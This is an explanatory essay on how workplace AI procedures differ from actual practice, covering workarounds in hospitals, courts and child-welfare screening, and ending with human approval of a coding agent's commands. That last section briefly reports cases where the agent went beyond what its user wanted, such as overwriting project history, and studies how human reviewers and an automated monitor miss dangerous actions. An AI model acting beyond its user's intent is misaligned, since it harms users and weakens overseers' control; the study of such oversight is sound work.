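# How AI systems are used in practice and how they were designed to be used: workarounds, unofficial procedures and distorted incentives

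## Official procedures and what people do instead

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) at work usually write down how staff should use it. This procedure, the official design, specifies the approved tool, who must check its output before anyone acts on it, and what record that person must leave. Part of it is in a policy document and part is built into the software, for instance as a button that someone must press before a case can move on. Actual practice is what staff do when they use the tool with other work waiting, and it often differs from the official design. Researchers in ergonomics, the study of people at work, have examined the same difference in cockpits, factories and hospitals since the mid-twentieth century, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

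A hypothetical clinic buys an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Under the clinic's policy, the physician reads the draft as soon as the patient leaves, corrects it from memory and signs it before it enters the patient's file. But the next patient is already waiting, so one physician leaves the drafts until evening, opens eleven in a row, looks at the medication list and the plan in each, and signs. A colleague also waits until evening but jots a few words on paper during every visit, and so catches mistakes that would otherwise be hard to spot six hours later. The policy provides for neither the delay nor the paper notes, but the paper notes make the medical notes safer.

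### Work as imagined, prescribed, disclosed and done

*Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines "work as imagined" as the assumptions, spoken or unspoken, that people hold about how they or others should work. "Work as done" is how someone actually does something, on one occasion or routinely. Hollnagel traces the distinction to the French ergonomists Ombredane and Faverge in 1955.

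He expects a gap because whoever writes a procedure has to imagine the working conditions as well as the task. A chip factory or a drug manufacturer can keep its conditions nearly constant, at considerable cost, but most workplaces can't. The clinic's policy assumes a few free minutes between patients, and without them there is no time for the reading step. People misjudge their own working day too, but they notice quickly and adjust. Someone who plans for other people, in another place and at a later time, gets little of that feedback, which makes the gap worse. AI procedures tend to have several such planners, such as the vendor, the compliance office and the managers who bought the tool.

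Hollnagel wants to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than force practice to match the plan or keep rewriting the plan to match practice, which constantly changes. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams go further in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, arguing that the solution should never be to make practice comply with the plan. "Never" seems too strong. Some steps exist to prevent patients from being given the wrong drug, and the hospital evidence below includes thousands of cases in which an official step apparently stopped a mismatch.

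The two terms also leave no room for what people write down or what they tell others. The psychologist Steven Shorrock therefore distinguished four kinds of work in a 2016 blog post, part of which Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) reproduces. In the clinic they would be:

- work as imagined: the managers' picture of a physician reading each draft with the visit fresh in mind
- work as prescribed: the text of the policy, which is to read, correct and sign
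- work as disclosed: the physician's answer to the quality committee, "I check all my notes"
- work as done: eleven signatures in a row after a glance at each draft

The four kinds of work overlap only partly, and Shorrock (2021) names some of the mismatches in his slides, *Mind the Gap*. A procedure that stays on the books although nobody works that way is "defunct". A practice that people leave out of their own accounts of the job is "taboo". In *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, Shorrock (2020) lists reasons for leaving things out: lack of knowledge about the work, difficulty in explaining it, and fear of the consequences. Fear is likely to matter a good deal with AI, because physicians who don't read the drafts would have to admit it to a manager who asks. Whatever their questions, surveys and interviews collect work-as-disclosed, meaning what people say about their work. Thompson,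 Shapiro and Ponton (2023), in *The importance of understanding work-as-done*, argue for direct observation on similar grounds, and note that Shorrock's list of kinds of work has since grown to nine.

### What counts as a workaround

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on some 300 articles. It defines a workaround as a "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing way of working, which people make to get past something they see as blocking a goal. The obstacle may be a broken machine, a rule or a manager's expectation, and the goal may be the organisation's or the person's own. In one example, insurance call-centre staff can't see a price until they have filled in every field on the screen, so they type in dummy data to get the customer a quote.

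Alter's definition excludes errors, such as a physician misreading a dose in the draft, because they are unintentional and serve no goal. It also excludes sabotage by outsiders. It includes cheating by staff, even psychiatrists fudging diagnosis codes, and Alter doesn't try to separate ethical workarounds from unethical ones. That breadth suits a general theory of why people depart from procedures, but a narrower definition works better for judging departures from an AI procedure. In this narrower sense, a workaround is a deliberate departure from the official design to get past an obstacle and finish the work. This excludes all sabotage, because saboteurs don't want the work finished, and it excludes laziness when there is no obstacle. A physician who signs unread drafts on an empty afternoon is avoiding the work, while one who skims them because the schedule leaves no time for reading is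 working around the schedule, though the software's log may look the same for both.

Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that studies had applied the word "workaround" to different phenomena, which puts some of the studies' theoretical conclusions in doubt. A workaround becomes an unofficial procedure when a team adopts it as its normal way of working.

### Why gaps last

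Many fixes made for one bad day stay in use. Alter reports on hospital interns who passed a list of workarounds on to the interns after them. He also describes a factory where engineers introduced a temporary manual fix for a new grinding machine and then couldn't remove it because the operators had come to depend on it.

In one explanation, published in 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules to gain legitimacy with regulators, funders and the public, who expect a proper organisation to have them. Following the rules closely would often interfere with the work, so the organisation displays the rules, avoids inspecting the work closely, and trusts its staff to cope. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. A rule that a person must check an AI output before it takes effect can easily be used in this way. A hospital can point to the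 rule when someone asks who controls the AI, whether or not the reviewers have time to review. One child welfare service in Alter's survey had to complete its assessments within seven days. Complex cases took longer, so the service invented a category called "Review Initial Assessment" to hide that work on them was still going on.

Practice can also drift away from official procedure gradually. In 1997 the engineer Jens Rasmussen described how managers push to cut costs while workers look for ways to reduce effort, so that practice moves step by step towards a safety limit that nobody can see clearly until they have crossed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar sequence behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier flights and judged it acceptable, and each judgement became the starting point for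 the next. Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied the day in 1994 when American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Over the years, each unit had sensibly adapted the written rules to its own job while assuming that the other units still followed them, which created danger when the units had to work together.

Hollnagel explains this in *The ETTO Principle* (2009) as an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People rarely have the time or information to be as thorough as a procedure requires, so they are only as careful as the situation allows. They rely on rules of thumb, such as "it looks fine" or "someone else will check it later", and keep doing so because this usually works. A physician who has signed two hundred accurate drafts will read the next one faster, and will usually be right to do so. On this view, the same habit produces both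 the usual good results and the occasional disaster, and pay or targets that reward speed make people even less thorough.

The three accounts are easy to run together, since each can end with a physician signing unread notes. They part over timing. Suppose the clinic records how long each draft stays open before signature. If management set up the review mainly for show, the times should be short from the first week and stay short, on quiet days as well as busy ones. Drift should show up as times that start long and shrink over months, with no particular day on which anyone decided to stop reading. If physicians are trading care against time, the numbers should follow the appointment book: short on a full day, longer when two patients cancel. (Shrinking times alone wouldn't prove drift. Practice makes people faster readers, so one would also want to know whether they were missing more of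 the wrong drafts.)

The remedies differ too. More minutes per patient should help a lot if the trade-off is the cause, but hardly at all if management never meant the step to change how people worked. Stricter inspection of a decoupled procedure may mainly improve the paperwork. Alter cites a study of an organisation whose quality-control group required forms for project plans. People sometimes entered invalid data to gain time, and the study's author concluded that tighter control may lead to more false data. One organisation can have all three problems at once.

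### Nurses and barcode scanners

A hospital study from before today's AI tools is a good baseline because it covers a safety check with a clear official design and counts the workarounds. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines scanners that nurses use at the bedside. The nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software compares both with the electronic order and raises an alert if something doesn't match.

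The researchers worked between 2003 and 2006 at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and in a group of four hospitals on the East Coast. They carried out 62 structured observations, shadowed nurses 31 times, interviewed 29 nurses along with pharmacists and managers, and sat in on staff meetings. They also used a hospital team's list of 202 ways that giving medication could fail, 92 of which involved the barcode system, and analysed one month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals, covering 307,698 administered medications.

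They found 15 types of workaround. In seven of these, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one they changed the order, recording a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved steps that the procedure didn't allow. For example, nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on carts, doorjambs and belt rings, or switched off the audible alarms to avoid waking people. Not every type would count as a workaround under Alter's test. Some nurses gave drugs without reading the relevant limits because the on-screen icon didn't show that there was anything to read, an error that the design made more likely.

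Koppel and colleagues sorted the 31 probable causes of the 15 types of workaround into five groups: 11 to do with the technology, 3 with the task, 12 with the organisation, 2 with the patient and 3 with the surroundings. Batteries died, carts didn't fit through doors, patients chewed their wristbands, and the pharmacy sent tablets in the wrong strength. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. Causes and workarounds rarely matched one to one. Skipping the drug scan, for example, was linked to 19 of the 31 causes.

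In this system, an override means that a nurse records a drug as given without a confirming scan. (With AI, it means a reviewer's decision to reject or change the output.) Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patient checks. These figures are not the rate of workarounds. They include exceptions that the designers provided, such as when a nurse reports that a torn barcode won't scan. They also miss some workarounds, because scanning the barcode copy on the doorjamb may not register as an override.

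The team also did not measure harm. They listed the errors that each workaround could cause but did not count how many occurred, and the nurses knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. The scanners also did some good. Over one year at the four East Coast hospitals, 23,828 mismatch alerts, nearly four for every thousand scans, apparently led staff to change what they were about to do. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, reports that barcodes improve accuracy and consistency, but that interruptions and poor fit with clinical work easily undo both.

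Of the three explanations, the trade-off fits these hospitals best. Koppel and colleagues attributed most of the workarounds to efforts to save time and called none of them malicious. Decoupling fits less well, because hospital committees routinely discussed the workarounds and some hospitals changed their policies in response. Drift is harder to rule out. The study has no month-by-month record of practice, and the team suspected that some old workarounds had become "best practices" and so were not counted, which is how drift would appear to people working in the hospitals.

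Applying these numbers to AI requires care because the scanner checks the nurse's work by testing whether a barcode matches the order, while in most AI procedures a person checks the machine's output and has to judge whether plausible text is right. That judgment takes longer, and a skipped check is harder to see.

### Defensibility

The barcode logs also raise a problem separate from safety. Months later, a patient, a court or a regulator may ask how somebody reached a decision. Defensibility is the ability to show who decided, on what evidence and for what reasons. A later reviewer needs the name of a person who made the decision and had the authority to make it, and the evidence that person saw, including any AI output before it was edited. The reviewer also needs reasons detailed enough for someone else to disagree with them, and a record that the organisation has preserved unaltered.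 The person affected needs a way to contest the decision before someone with the power to change it. In the invented clinic, the signature under the note supplies a name and a time, but if the software discards the original draft, nobody can later tell what the physician corrected, or whether there was anything to correct.

Whether an action can be defended later doesn't always depend on whether it followed the procedure. One nurse in the study by Koppel and colleagues overrode an alert and typed that she had given half of a 20 mg tablet, which the pharmacy had sent for a 10 mg order. Anyone can understand that entry years later. But 24,620 of the month's medication overrides recorded only that the barcode wouldn't scan, without indicating whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault. An incorrect entry with no override and nothing visibly wrong is worse. If a nurse draws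 4 mg of morphine from a 10 mg syringe and leaves the automatic entry as it is, the chart looks complete but shows a dose that the patient never received.

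## Workarounds when an approved AI tool does not fit the job

The nurses in the barcode study had to work around dead batteries and narrow doors. People using approved AI tools face similar obstacles, and some that are specific to AI. A model needs inputs that resemble its training data, and its output has to reach someone who is able and willing to act on it. Designers tend to assume both. When either is missing, staff compensate by taking another photograph, rewording a question or waiting for a better time to telephone.

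After a few weeks this is how the team works. It is rarely recorded, because the software has fields for the image and the score but none for the effort of getting a usable image or persuading a colleague to take the score seriously. A manager who sees regular use in the log may reasonably conclude that the tool fits the job. In *AI @ Work*, Neff, McGrath and Prakash found extra, hidden work of this kind when they read more than 400 news, academic and industry reports from 2019 and 2020. They were looking for failures, so their collection shows how varied the problem is but not how common it is.

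Staff who meet such a mismatch can depart from the official design in four main ways:

- They skip the tool and do the job as they did before it arrived.
- They change its inputs to get the output they want, much as a nurse does who scans a copy of a patient's barcode taped to a doorjamb.
- They ignore its output while the record shows that they used it.
- They add manual steps that the procedure doesn't mention, such as a paper list or a script that tidies the data first.

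Usage figures show fairly quickly when people skip the tool. If they add steps of their own, the official record is accurate but incomplete. Cases where they change the inputs or ignore the outputs are much harder to find, because the record looks the same as if they had complied.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. In 2020 Thailand had around 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to Heaven (2020), in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose reading could take ten weeks. Google's deep-learning system identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation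 of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied its use in 11 clinics, observing and interviewing nurses over eight months.

The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The clinics often had poor light, and nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye was healthy. Nurses sometimes retook the photograph, or edited it and tried again. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reported that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the time and travel an on-the-spot referral would require. Slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic, where patients had been waiting since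 6 a.m., staff screened ten people in the first two hours.

Retaking a photograph in better light gives the model the kind of picture it needs, but editing one until the software accepts it is risky. A dark patch can hide the lesion the nurse is screening for, and the patient may go home with a clear result for an eye that nobody has seen properly. Observation and interviews can establish that nurses did these things, but not how often. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists review a rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone makes a referral. This keeps the safety check and gives the doubtful cases to somebody qualified to judge them.

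The model itself did well in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial on 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, while the specialists who re-read every image caught 84.8%. But accuracy on readable images was not the nurses' main complaint. The trial referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines diseased eyes with ungradable images and poor eyesight, so we can't tell from it how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph.

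Later studies elsewhere suggest that the threshold is still a problem, and that removing it isn't a solution. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, reports that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable in several studies. In another study, the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist only 16%. By contrast, the software in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) graded 99.5% of 686 eyes at an Indian health centre. Human graders judged 50 of those eyes unreadable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the software returned a result for 46 of the 50. A nurse there would have little reason to retake a picture, even one that a human grader could not read.

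### Phone calls at Duke

In the emergency department of Duke University Hospital, the difficulty was getting staff to act on warnings of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors can treat if they recognise it early. The hospital's previous warning system had produced pop-ups more than a hundred times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) helped to build the replacement, Sepsis Watch, which went live in November 2018, and describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Every hour, Sepsis Watch estimates each patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours. The alerts go to a rapid response nurse with an iPad, who telephones the emergency physician about every patient who has a risk score above 60% or already meets the criteria for sepsis. The physician then decides whether to treat.

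So nurses rang senior doctors they often didn't know, about patients they hadn't examined, to pass on a score nobody could explain. Only about one in five patients above the 60% threshold went on to meet the criteria. Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight nurses and seven physicians, four of whom had helped to develop the programme. One physician complained that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call an hour later, so the alert repeated a suspicion the physician already had. Physicians described the calls as disruptive, and some had seen serious cases that didn't prompt a call.

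The nurses worked out ways to make the calls more welcome. One described to Sandhu a script in which the nurse says that the patient has come up as high risk, mentions the presenting complaint and the tests and drugs already ordered, then asks whether the physician is thinking of sepsis. The details were meant to show that the nurse had read the chart. Nurses also avoided certain times of day and gauged a doctor's mood before bringing up the algorithm, according to WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020). Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call this repair work, meaning the effort to mend working relationships that a new system has disrupted. Nurses did most of this work, and organisations seldom notice or reward work of this kind.

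WIRED presents the chart check as the nurses' own tactic, while Sandhu's description of the workflow includes it as a standard step, so the hospital may have adopted it. Improvised explanations of the software were less helpful. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched medical records for keywords, and a physician who hears that explanation may trust or dismiss an alert for the wrong reason. The project team changed its training and documentation after learning of such beliefs.

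The timing of the calls is more worrying. The protocol required nurses to call immediately about each high-risk patient. Hao reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that the nurses decided instead to call once a day about several patients, when the physicians were least busy. This reduced friction, but at Duke the average time from admission to sepsis was about two hours, so a patient who turned red on the iPad just after the daily call could be seriously ill long before the next one. Presumably the nurses still called at once about the worst cases. If they didn't, the daily call improved their relationship with the physicians but lost the benefit of the early warning.

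Hospital managers reported that the programme had dramatically improved care, but the cause is unclear. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' reminders had improved care by keeping sepsis on physicians' minds, whatever the model's scores were. One physician in Sandhu's study similarly felt more vigilant about sepsis while half expecting the phone to ring. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, have since tested the model on patients at Summa Health, a community health system. If Elish and Watkins's suspicion is right, a hospital that adopts the model without the nurses' calls should expect much less improvement than Duke reported.

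### Radiologists and judges who left the output out

Duke's nurses put in extra work so that physicians would consider the score. Other professionals have kept an approved tool running but made their decisions without it.

Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). One used AI to look for breast cancer, one to look for lung cancer and one to estimate bone age from X-rays. In all three, the AI's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation, which left the radiologist less certain. Only the lung radiologists consistently used the results in their final judgements. They took time to question the AI's findings, going back to the scan and working out how its result related to their own. Radiologists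 in the other two departments didn't do this, and the AI's results had no real influence on their decisions.

A radiologist with a queue of scans may be sensible to set aside a second opinion that comes without an explanation. But a hospital that counts all these readings as AI-assisted overestimates how much its radiologists use the AI. Breast-screening software has improved since then, and some hospitals now use it at a different point in the work. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI risk score helped determine whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram. The full screening results, published in 2025, showed 29% more cancers detected with 44% less reading. Much of that reduction came from changing how many radiologists read each mammogram, which an extra opinion at the end of an unchanged procedure can't do.

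Workarounds in courts are more deliberate. Many American courts use risk scores, which estimate from a defendant's record and circumstances how likely the person is to reoffend or miss a hearing. For *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin observed criminal courts and online newsrooms. She found that legal professionals were slow to use the scores, criticised them openly and gamed them, which can mean adjusting the answers on a questionnaire until it produces the score they think is right. Christin analysed the result as decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

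*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss's interview study with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing risk instrument. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Pruss argues that this was due to the organisation around the instrument rather than to professional pride or distrust of computers. Counties differed in when they ordered background reports on defendants, the state's sentencing commission had altered the instrument after years of opposition, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges. A campaign to increase judges' trust in algorithms would not have changed these conditions.

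Neither court study shows whether defendants were better off. A judge who ignores a poor score avoids its errors but keeps making any errors the judge was already making. Finding out which matters more would require comparing the decisions and their outcomes, and interviews about non-use don't provide that comparison.

### Overrides in Allegheny County

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of that missing comparison. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score the risk that a child will later be removed from home, from 1 to 20. Screeners see the score along with the caller's allegations and the family's history. The default is to investigate the highest-scoring reports, and a screener who disagrees needs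 a supervisor's approval.

For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of the scores it displayed. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They worked out the correct score for each affected call, then checked how closely screeners had followed the displayed one. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. They seem to have used the score and noticed, at least some of the time, when it didn't match what they were hearing and reading.

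That is encouraging, with some qualifications. The recalculated score is a better estimate of what the model should have produced, but it can still be wrong about a child's safety. Screeners also had information that the model lacked, which gave them a fair chance of spotting a wrong score. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary lacks that advantage. The finding also describes only a tendency, so screeners may still have missed many wrong scores.

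In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton, Anna Kawakami and colleagues examined four years of the county's decisions. If the score alone had decided which calls to investigate, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%. With the screeners' decisions it was 9%. In interviews, screeners said they weighed the whole situation and adjusted for things they thought the tool got wrong. The 20% is hypothetical, since the county never let the score decide alone, and a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that screeners picked the right children. The comparison does show that following the score more closely would have widened the gap, an effect that an adherence figure doesn't measure.

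Kawakami and colleagues spent time with the screeners for a companion study, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They found that screeners disagreed with the tool partly because it predicts events over the following two years, while screeners are mainly asking whether a child is safe now. A screener who sets aside a high score may therefore be judging immediate safety, which is the hotline's purpose. Screeners also felt organisational pressure over how they used the tool, even though the county's procedure permits overrides. When they departed from the recommendation, they were mostly still following the official design, so a manager who treats these departures as disobedience discourages the judgement that the design calls for.

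### Language models and the work of making them usable

A retinal scanner has one use, and its developers can at least specify the picture it needs. An approved chatbot usually comes with rules about confidential data and a reminder to check the output, but very little guidance on how to do a particular job with it. Staff have to work that out themselves, which makes it harder to distinguish using the tool from working around it.

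*Making AI Work* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) includes a first-person account of one such workaround by Shane Lee, a member of the professional staff at the University of Technology Sydney. The university wanted non-technical staff to be able to ask questions about a staff development fund through Microsoft Copilot, but the fund's transaction log would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. Lee wrote a Python script that joined and summarised the raw data, and gave the resulting short reports to Copilot. Staff could then ask their questions, though about a summary Lee had designed rather than the full log.

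Writing the script was easier than dealing with the organisation. By Lee's account, a manager publicly questioned his job title, and a senior leader insisted that the solution cost nothing and go through a central approval process. Lee developed it in private. UTS's *The invisible labour of making AI functional with workarounds* acknowledges that this made it shadow IT, a system outside official governance. The solution evidently met a need, as the paper reports that hundreds of academics now receive timely, accurate financial statements through this work.

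Lee is the only witness to much of the story and had good reason to view the workaround favorably, which the paper's wording, "what I perceived," partly reflects. The paper does not count wrong answers before and after the workaround. The technical obstacle is also dated, since newer AI agents can write and run a script like Lee's on request. But someone still has to maintain the script when the finance system changes, and at first only Lee could. If a summary leaves out a category of spending, Copilot will answer questions about the fund without it, and nobody reading the answer will know it is missing.

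Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, followed eight final-year master's students in Paris who were also working as interns, consultants or research assistants. Over seven months they collected 30 hours of group meetings, 400 pages of notes and more than 600 chatbot conversations. The students had to cut their work into pieces that the model could handle. A legal intern found that she had to split what felt like one task into a series of small steps, because the model did poorly when given the whole problem at once. An economics student started a separate chat for each question because too much context made the answers worse.

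Checking the chatbot's output was the bigger burden. The chatbot made writing faster but gave the students much more to read, and it could sound enough like a lawyer or an economist that errors were easy to miss. Several students therefore moved towards tasks that were easy to check. Code was popular because they could see whether it ran, although code that runs can still be wrong. Some chose tasks outside their own field, where they knew less and so worried less about the answer. One student liked to tell the chatbot that the task was very important for his work. He admitted that it was hard to tell whether this helped, but it made him feel he had made enough effort.

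The eight students attended an elite institution, were paid to take part and used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the details may not apply to an insurance office in late 2026. The shift towards easily checked tasks is still worth watching for elsewhere. Some of it is good judgement about where a chatbot is reliable, and some of it is people using the chatbot where they are least able to notice that it is wrong, but from the outside it all looks like healthy adoption.

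### Telling a repair from a defeat

The same kind of workaround can help or harm, so it is better judged by whether it serves the purpose of the official step than by its form. A reviewer can write down the bad outcome that the step exists to prevent, pick the cases where that outcome is most likely, and follow them through the workaround. The workaround repairs the design if someone still catches those cases in time to act, but it defeats the step's purpose if they go unnoticed, even if the work goes more smoothly.

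At Duke, when a patient becomes high-risk at an awkward hour, reading the chart before calling helps the patient if it takes only minutes, but holding the alert for the next day's call does not. In the Thai clinics, when a patient with early eye disease has a poor photograph, taking another in better light is acceptable. Editing the photograph probably is not, and discouraging the patient from taking part is acceptable only if the older, slower route to a specialist is still open. In Allegheny County, the tool is meant to find children in danger, so a screener who overrides a wrong score is using it as intended, even though the adherence figures get worse.

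The test is weakest where people disagree about the tool's purpose. A court's risk score might be meant to make sentences more consistent, to keep low-risk people out of jail or to reassure the public, and a judge who ignores it could be defeating one of these aims while serving another. Nobody can call the judge's habit a repair until someone with the authority to choose has said which aim counts.

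A workaround can also be acceptable in one case and cause trouble in a later one, so it matters what goes into the record. An extra phone call doesn't change the patient's data. A court officer who changes an answer to lower an unfair score may well help the defendant, but the false answer stays on file. The next judge will read it as fact, and a developer may use it to train the next version of the software.

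## Human review that turns into routine approval

Reviewers of AI output often have less information than Allegheny County's call screeners and much more to review, and nearly everything they see is fine. People in this position tend to start approving output without properly reviewing it. Few of them decide to do this, and the approval log looks much the same before and after the change.

### How the habit forms

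A coding agent is a program that writes software for a developer and can run commands on the developer's computer. Many commands are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but some delete work or send private data elsewhere. The AI company Anthropic therefore designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for the developer's approval before it ran a command or changed a file.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gets 100 of these prompts a day, that one in a thousand would do real damage if approved, and that reading one properly takes 15 seconds. Reading them all would take 25 minutes a day, and the developer would have to do this for ten working days, more than four hours in total, to stop one bad command on average. Approving a prompt without reading it takes a second and gives the same result 999 times out of 1,000.

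For the first few days the developer reads every command and finds nothing wrong. Common commands become familiar enough to approve at a glance. But unfamiliar commands appear in the same box, usually in the middle of other work, and after a while the developer only glances at those too, treating the prompt as an interruption to clear. Very little corrects this habit, because wrongly rejecting a command delays the work immediately, while wrongly approving one may do no visible damage, or may cause problems that surface weeks later, when nobody connects them with the approval.

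Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The physician with eleven drafts to sign and an insurer's doctor who signs off claims in batches are in a similar position.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how well people review Claude Code's permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment the vendor had set up, and approved or rejected its requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

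The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that judges each action before it runs, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

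| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows that the testers stopped only about one in twenty of the 116 commands that got past the automated check. Using the testers as a second check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habit would explain this decline, but part of it could be because testers who clicked through quickly reached their fiftieth prompt sooner and were overrepresented in the later figure. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, which would help rule this out.

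Habit formed during the session also can't explain most of the misses, because even the early group let five out of six dangerous commands through. The testers may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or many may not have recognised the command as dangerous or much minded what happened to a vendor's test machine. The remedy depends on which explanation applies, since training helps only people who can't recognise the danger. Showing each tester the command again afterwards and asking whether it was safe would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Anthropic reports no such follow-up.

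The result warrants caution. Anthropic had an interest in people doing badly, because it sells the product and published the experiment in the announcement that the automated check would replace the prompts by default. The testers also weren't working on their own code. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and know better which files matter, but they may also have a deadline and a much longer history of harmless prompts. The testers were probably more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

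So 13.6% is a poor estimate of the catch rate in any real company, but developers probably do catch fewer of these commands than the automated check. To match it, developers on their own projects would need a catch rate more than six times that of the testers, and a bias of that size seems unlikely.

Clearly dangerous commands are also easier for an automated check to catch. Anthropic's earlier post reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a piece of work without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has an advantage over the software here because they know what they meant by the request.

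False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. The version in the earlier post wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. There is no matching figure for how often the testers rejected something harmless.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Customers are using these systems, so mistakes there do the most harm. The advice seems at odds with Anthropic's own experiment, in which people missed six in every seven dangerous commands. It makes sense if people read one important change far more carefully than the hundredth prompt of the day, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

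### Approvals, plans and disabled prompts

Anthropic reports that, outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure in the earlier post was 93%. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so careful reviewers would approve most of them too.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes once, in plain language, and concerns something the developer has opinions about. Rejecting it takes little effort and is often just a way to ask for changes. The difference therefore doesn't measure how attentive people are, but it suggests that people who routinely approve commands are willing to object when asked about something they can judge and care about.

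Many users have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns permission checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval, and that share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are narrow, but others allow any program written in a common language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything.

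Turning off the checks is a workaround if an employer's procedure requires a person to approve each command. It is easier to detect than unread approvals, because the changed setting can be seen. Because people can turn off checks, the 97% covers only the prompts they still see, after many have silenced the commands they found most repetitive. The remaining prompts are probably somewhat less routine than the full set, yet people approve nearly all of them.

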